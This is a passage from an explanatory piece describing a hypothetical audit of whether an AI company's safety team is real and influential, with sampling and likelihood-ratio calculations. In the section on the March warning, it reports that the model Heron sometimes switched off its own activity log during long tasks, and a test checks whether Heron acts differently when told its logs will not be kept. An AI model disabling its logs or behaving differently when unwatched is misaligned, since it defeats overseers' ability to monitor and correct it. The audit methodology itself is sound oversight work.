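| 14–16 | Draft report | Both groups | 20 |
| 17–18 | Correction of facts | Larkfield comments, lead auditor decides | 5 |
| 19–20 | Publication | Lead auditor | 5 |
| Six months later | Follow-up | Two members of the records team | 10 |

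The total is 170 working days. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sketches a plan for auditors who work inside a developer but report to its board. It allows 80 to 100 days for each area, such as the company's ability to respond to incidents. Larkfield's audit covers more than one of these areas, and outsiders need time to get to know the company, so 170 days isn't generous. The six people from Apollo Research will spend about 500 working days between them at OpenAI over four months, though they will also run their own experiments.

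### Terms of reference and choice of panel

The terms of reference set out the question, the period and the rules. At Larkfield the question is whether the safety researchers can do sound work and whether the company acts on it, and the period is the past 12 months. The lead auditor negotiates the terms with a board committee because the audit is partly about the executives. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) describes a similar arrangement for internal auditors, who report to the board and are independent of senior management.

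Larkfield may withhold customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the same three exceptions for Anthropic's arrangement with METR. None of them would let Larkfield hide how long researchers wait for chips. But a manager could use legal privilege to hide arguments about a launch by copying a lawyer into every one. The terms therefore require Larkfield to list each document it withholds as privileged, with its date, general subject and recipients.

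Larkfield also commits in advance to what it will do if the audit goes badly. Homewood and colleagues describe three options for a company that fails a compliance review: delay nothing, delay certain actions until it has fixed the key areas, or delay them until it has fixed everything. Larkfield takes the middle option and promises not to release Heron's successor until it has dealt with any serious failure in researchers' access or influence. Homewood and colleagues warn that this gives a company a reason to rush through an inadequate fix, so the auditors, not Larkfield, decide when a problem is fixed.

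Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could serve as reviewers. Large accounting firms know how to run a compliance review and protect secrets, but know little about advanced AI. Organisations that evaluate models, such as METR, have the opposite strengths. A team can combine the two, but it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. At Larkfield, the records team comes from an audit firm that the company neither chose nor pays directly, and the lead auditor signs the whole report.

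The panel consists of three researchers from Larkfield's main fields, a computer-security specialist and a researcher who finished her doctorate two years ago. None of them may own shares in Larkfield, a condition that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets for its evaluators. OpenAI has to approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Larkfield has a similar right but must give its reasons in writing. It objects to two candidates. The lead auditor replaces one because he advises a competitor, but keeps the other, who once criticised Heron's safety tests in public.

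### The self-assessment and the records behind it

Larkfield's self-assessment is 20 pages long. The lead auditor turns it into a numbered list of claims that a record could prove false, and Larkfield's head of research signs the list. A sentence such as "safety is central to our culture" doesn't qualify. The final list has 64 claims, and the auditors commit to checking the four most important.

| Claim in the self-assessment | Record the auditors request |
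|---|---|
| **Staff:** 45 people work full time on safety research | A year of payroll records and project assignments, with the date each person joined or left the team |
| **Compute:** Safety research used 6 percent of research computing power last year | The full log of computing jobs, all requests for chips, and the code for 40 random jobs with a safety label |
| **Access:** The team gets every new model within five days of its first use inside the company | Permission logs for all models, including those without a public name |
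| **Influence:** A warning in March delayed Heron's release by three weeks | The warning itself, saved copies of the release calendar, managers' messages and the training records |

Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's sources into four kinds. Structural sources, such as organisation charts, show how a company intends to govern itself, and procedural sources show how it turns policies into routines. Operational sources, such as messages and interviews, show what people do in practice. Technical sources include models and system logs. Gomez and colleagues use the credit agency Equifax to show why good paperwork isn't enough. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

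The auditors at Larkfield therefore ask mostly for operational and technical records. They need more than OpenAI is offering its assessors. OpenAI's list, as quoted by ITPro, includes model checkpoints, source code, data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with researchers, but not payroll, the queue for chips or the messages in which managers decide on a launch.

Giving outsiders these records is risky. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The auditors therefore read Larkfield's messages in a room on its premises, and software logs every file they open.

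The auditors find three of the four claims partly wrong before the site visit begins. Payroll lists 45 people, but nine moved over from content moderation a month before the audit and still do their old jobs, which leaves 36 researchers. The claimed 6 percent of computing power for safety includes filters for Larkfield's products, and the share is 4 percent without them. Larkfield had described five new models, but the permission logs list six. The safety team got access to five within four days and to the sixth, an internal coding model, after 40 days. The claim about Heron's release takes longer to check.

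### Sampling the other claims

Checking the other 60 claims would take 120 days at about two days per claim, so the auditors check a random sample of 15. Homewood and colleagues similarly describe reviewers testing a random set of a company's controls, the specific measures it uses to carry out its policy.

If k of N claims are false and the auditors check n of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false claim = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

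C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. C(N, n) counts every set of claims the auditors could draw, and C(N − k, n) counts the sets that contain only true claims. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of missing every false claim. If 6 of Larkfield's 60 claims are false, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − C(54, 15) ÷ C(60, 15) = 1 − 0.163 = about 84 percent

The auditors would need to check 23 claims to raise this to 95 percent. If 12 claims were false, 15 checks would find at least one of them 98 percent of the time, but if only one were false, they would find it just 25 percent of the time. Random checks would therefore probably catch a company that misstates many things but would often miss a single important lie, so the auditors always check the four main claims.

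The formula works only if every set of 15 claims is equally likely to be drawn. If Larkfield chose which claims to show, it could pick 15 true ones, and the chance of finding a false one would be zero. It could show 54 of the 60 claims and still hide all six false ones.

A company can also weaken the test in less obvious ways. If Larkfield added 60 trivial but true claims to the list, the chance of finding one of the six false ones would fall from 84 to 56 percent, so the lead auditor removes trivial claims before numbering the rest. She draws the sample only after Larkfield has signed the list, so that the company can't reword the claims it knows she will check. If Larkfield refuses to provide a record for a claim, the auditors count that claim as unconfirmed and don't replace it with an easier one.

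The formula also assumes that checking a false claim always exposes it. If a check exposed a false claim only 70 percent of the time, the chance of catching at least one of the six would drop to about 70 percent.

At Larkfield, 13 of the 15 claims hold up and two are false. One gives the wrong date for a training course. The other matters more, because Larkfield said it answers every request to publish a paper within 30 days, but three papers waited more than five months. Two false claims out of 15 could plausibly mean anything from 2 to 22 false claims among the 60, so the auditors describe the two errors and don't publish an error rate.

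### Did the warning in March change the release?

Larkfield says that its safety team found a fault in Heron in March, and that the company delayed the launch from 2 April to 23 April as a result. According to the team, Heron sometimes switched off its own activity log during long tasks. The auditors check the story in four steps:

1. They find the warning, a message that a researcher sent to two managers on 11 March.
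2. They compare saved copies of the release calendar. On 8 March, three days before the warning, Larkfield had already moved the launch to 16 April because a data centre wasn't ready. It moved the launch to 23 April on 13 March.
3. They look for earlier plans to fix the fault and find none. Engineers began retraining Heron on 14 March.
4. They check that the public got the version that the safety team had retested. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that a computer calculates from a model's files and that change if the files do. The fingerprints match.

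The warning led to a real fix, but it caused only one week of the three-week launch delay, and the data centre caused the rest. Larkfield may not have meant to exaggerate, since whoever wrote the self-assessment may have known only the first and last dates.

A company will naturally mention the warnings it heeded. Gomez and colleagues also propose checking whether any release went ahead despite documented, unresolved safety concerns. The auditors find one such release, a coding tool that Larkfield launched in September without answering a researcher's memo about it. The memo is one of 20 findings that they trace through the company's records. Nine led to a change, seven were refused with reasons, and four got no response.

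### The site visit

#### Interviews

The records team spends half an hour in private with each of the 45 people on Larkfield's list. According to Homewood and colleagues, employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, think that speaking up won't change anything, or have money at stake. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which people were dishonest as a group when they shared a reward. A successful launch is such a reward at a company whose staff own shares, so a researcher there might play down a problem even if nobody has threatened her. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous interviews and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. Larkfield sends its staff a signed list of subjects they are free to discuss.

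The auditors ask junior researchers what they last requested, how long it took to arrive, and which of their findings got no response. They put the same questions to the team's director and to a product manager. They finish by asking what the audit has overlooked. Sydney Von Arx, who criticised the limits on OpenAI's assessors, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

The auditors take the names of former employees from payroll, so Larkfield can't steer them towards sympathetic ones. Twelve researchers left in the past two years, and eight agree to talk away from the company's premises. Some may be bitter and others now work for competitors, so the auditors treat what they say as leads to check. Three of them describe a director who turned down a large request for computing power in June and made it clear that he didn't want to see another. The request log shows 14 large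 requests in the first half of the year and two in the second, and six current researchers confirm that they stopped making them. Larkfield reported in its self-assessment that it approved 90 percent of requests, but that figure leaves out the requests researchers decided not to make.

#### An unplanned analysis

Before the visit, the panel wrote down three research questions and told nobody at Larkfield what they were. On the first morning, it draws one at random and gives the safety team 48 hours to answer it with its usual resources. The question drawn is whether Heron behaves differently when told in its instructions that nobody will keep its logs. The closest method in Homewood and colleagues' list is a walkthrough, in which a reviewer watches a process from start to finish and notes who does each part.

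Two researchers reach an answer in 30 hours. The panel gives them no credit for speed, because they got chips within 20 minutes when the typical wait in the month before the visit was 31 hours. It is more interested in the answer. The researchers found a small difference in behaviour, said it could be due to chance, and described a larger experiment that would settle the matter. AI agents wrote most of the code. When the panel asks one of the researchers why she trusts the code, she shows them a mistake she caught that would have reversed the result.

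This is good evidence that the researchers are competent and have working access to Heron, but it doesn't show whether they have influence or whether they pick important questions when left to themselves. To judge their choice of questions, the panel reads 12 randomly chosen pieces of the team's work from the past year, including two failed experiments.

### How much each piece of evidence counts

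On the last afternoon, the panel meets alone to weigh what it has learned. It can use a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the team is real divided by its probability if the team is ceremonial.

Suppose 88 percent of real teams would produce a polished self-assessment, and so would 80 percent of ceremonial ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.88 ÷ 0.80 = 1.1, so a polished report is very weak evidence that a team is real. Suppose also that auditors could trace launch decisions back to warnings at 60 percent of real teams but only 15 percent of ceremonial ones. That ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4, so finding such a link is stronger evidence.

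A panel member who thought beforehand that the team was equally likely to be real or ceremonial would start with odds of 1 and multiply:

odds that the team is real = 1 × 1.1 × 4 = 4.4

probability that the team is real = 4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 1) = about 81 percent

The polished report alone would have raised the probability only from 50 to 52 percent. The final probability also depends on the starting one, so somebody who began at 30 percent would end at about 65 percent.

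We can multiply the ratios only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know which kind of team it is. Among ceremonial teams, for example, those with a polished report must be no more likely than the others to have decisions traceable to a warning. That could easily be false, because a company that hires good writers for its self-assessment might also stage short delays. If 40 percent of ceremonial teams with polished reports had traceable decisions, the second ratio would be 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5. The odds would then be 1.65, and the probability only 62 percent.

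Interviews can mislead a panel in the same way. If three researchers each report a problem, and each report has a ratio of 2, multiplying the ratios starting from even odds gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89 percent. But if all three heard about the problem from the same colleague, the panel has only one independent report, and the probability is 67 percent. The panel should therefore ask each researcher how they learned of the problem.

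Nobody has measured these ratios for safety teams, so the panel doesn't publish a percentage, but the calculation still helps it decide how to spend time. It suggests that a day spent tracing decisions is far more informative than a day spent reviewing the self-assessment. It also shows why the auditors choose which findings to trace, since this makes it harder for Larkfield's managers to prepare both kinds of evidence at once.

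### Draft, corrections and follow-up

Larkfield receives the draft in week 17 and has ten working days to comment. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. Larkfield sends 23 comments:

- Nine point out factual errors and include a record as proof. The auditors correct all nine.
- Eight dispute a judgment, such as whether 4 percent of computing power is too little. The judgments stay, and Larkfield's replies appear in an appendix.
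- Six ask for redactions. The auditors accept four, which concern model architecture and an unfixed security flaw, and reject two, which would have hidden the waiting time for chips.

The auditors can reject a redaction because the terms of reference limit redactions to a few narrow categories, much like Anthropic's agreement with METR.

For the format of each finding, the auditors borrow from a sample in Gomez and colleagues, which has a risk rating, the likely impact, a recommendation, management's response and the name of whoever has to act. One of Larkfield's findings reads as follows:

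| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| Finding | Large requests for computing power fell from 14 to two after a refusal in June |
| Impact | Researchers no longer propose experiments that might reveal serious faults |
| Recommendation | Reserve a fixed amount of computing power that the safety team can use without a manager's approval |
| Response | Larkfield agrees to a six-month trial |
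| Owner | Head of computing infrastructure, by the end of the next quarter |

The public gets the report in week 20, along with a list of every request Larkfield refused. The board gets the full version. Six months later, two auditors return to check whether the reserved computing power exists and whether the team has used it. In the meantime, an internal audit unit can track the recommendations. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture such a unit, so the outside auditors verify the records themselves.

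### The verdict and its expiry

In their verdict, the auditors grade each component as strong, adequate or weak, and state how much assurance they can offer. They do not give an overall pass or fail. Gomez and colleagues distinguish reasonable assurance, which requires enough suitable evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, from limited assurance, which is all auditors can offer if they saw less evidence.

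| Component | Grade | Assurance | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Adequate | Reasonable | 36 able researchers, though Larkfield claimed 45 |
| Computing power | Weak | Reasonable | A 4 percent share, and researchers who have stopped asking for more |
| Access | Adequate | Reasonable | Fast for five models, but 40 days for the sixth |
| Freedom | Weak | Limited | Three papers held for more than five months; four former employees not interviewed |
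| Influence | Adequate | Limited | 16 of 20 findings got a change or a reasoned refusal; some board minutes withheld |
| Quality and use | Strong | Reasonable | Sound work in the random sample, an honest answer to the unplanned question, and a fix that reached Heron |

According to the summary, Larkfield has a real safety team that does good research and usually gets an answer from managers, but the company overstates the team's size and gives it too little computing power.

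A separate paragraph lists what the auditors couldn't check. Larkfield withheld the minutes of two board meetings as legally privileged. Four former researchers didn't reply, and they may have had the most to say. The auditors can't count warnings that nobody wrote down. They also relied on Larkfield's own logs and couldn't rule out a careful forgery, although the spot checks would have made one difficult. Nobody can tell whether a team that found last year's faults would notice an entirely new kind.

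The grades expire after 12 months, in line with the yearly reviews that Homewood and colleagues suggest. Some may lapse earlier. Gomez and colleagues observe that findings about a company's governance stay valid for longer than findings about a model, which can go out of date as soon as someone discovers a new way to attack it. The report therefore names the events that would void each grade:

| Event | Grades that lapse |
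|---|---|
| Nine or more of the 36 researchers leave or change jobs within six months | People, quality and use |
| Larkfield splits up the team or changes whom it reports to | Freedom, influence |
| The safety share of computing power falls below 3 percent for a quarter | Computing power |
| Larkfield releases a major model that the team had for less than two weeks | Access, influence |
| A serious incident occurs that the team had warned about, or that Larkfield's monitoring should have caught | Influence, quality and use |
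| Anyone shows that Larkfield supplied a false record | All |

The thresholds are matters of judgment, but the panel sets them before anyone knows which of these events will happen. Larkfield must report any such event to the auditors within ten days, or all its grades lapse. After a report, the auditors publish a notice listing the grades that no longer hold. Larkfield can ask for a short review of the affected components, which Gomez and colleagues estimate takes six to eight weeks. A review that short offers only limited assurance, so a grade that had reasonable assurance can regain it only at the next full audit.
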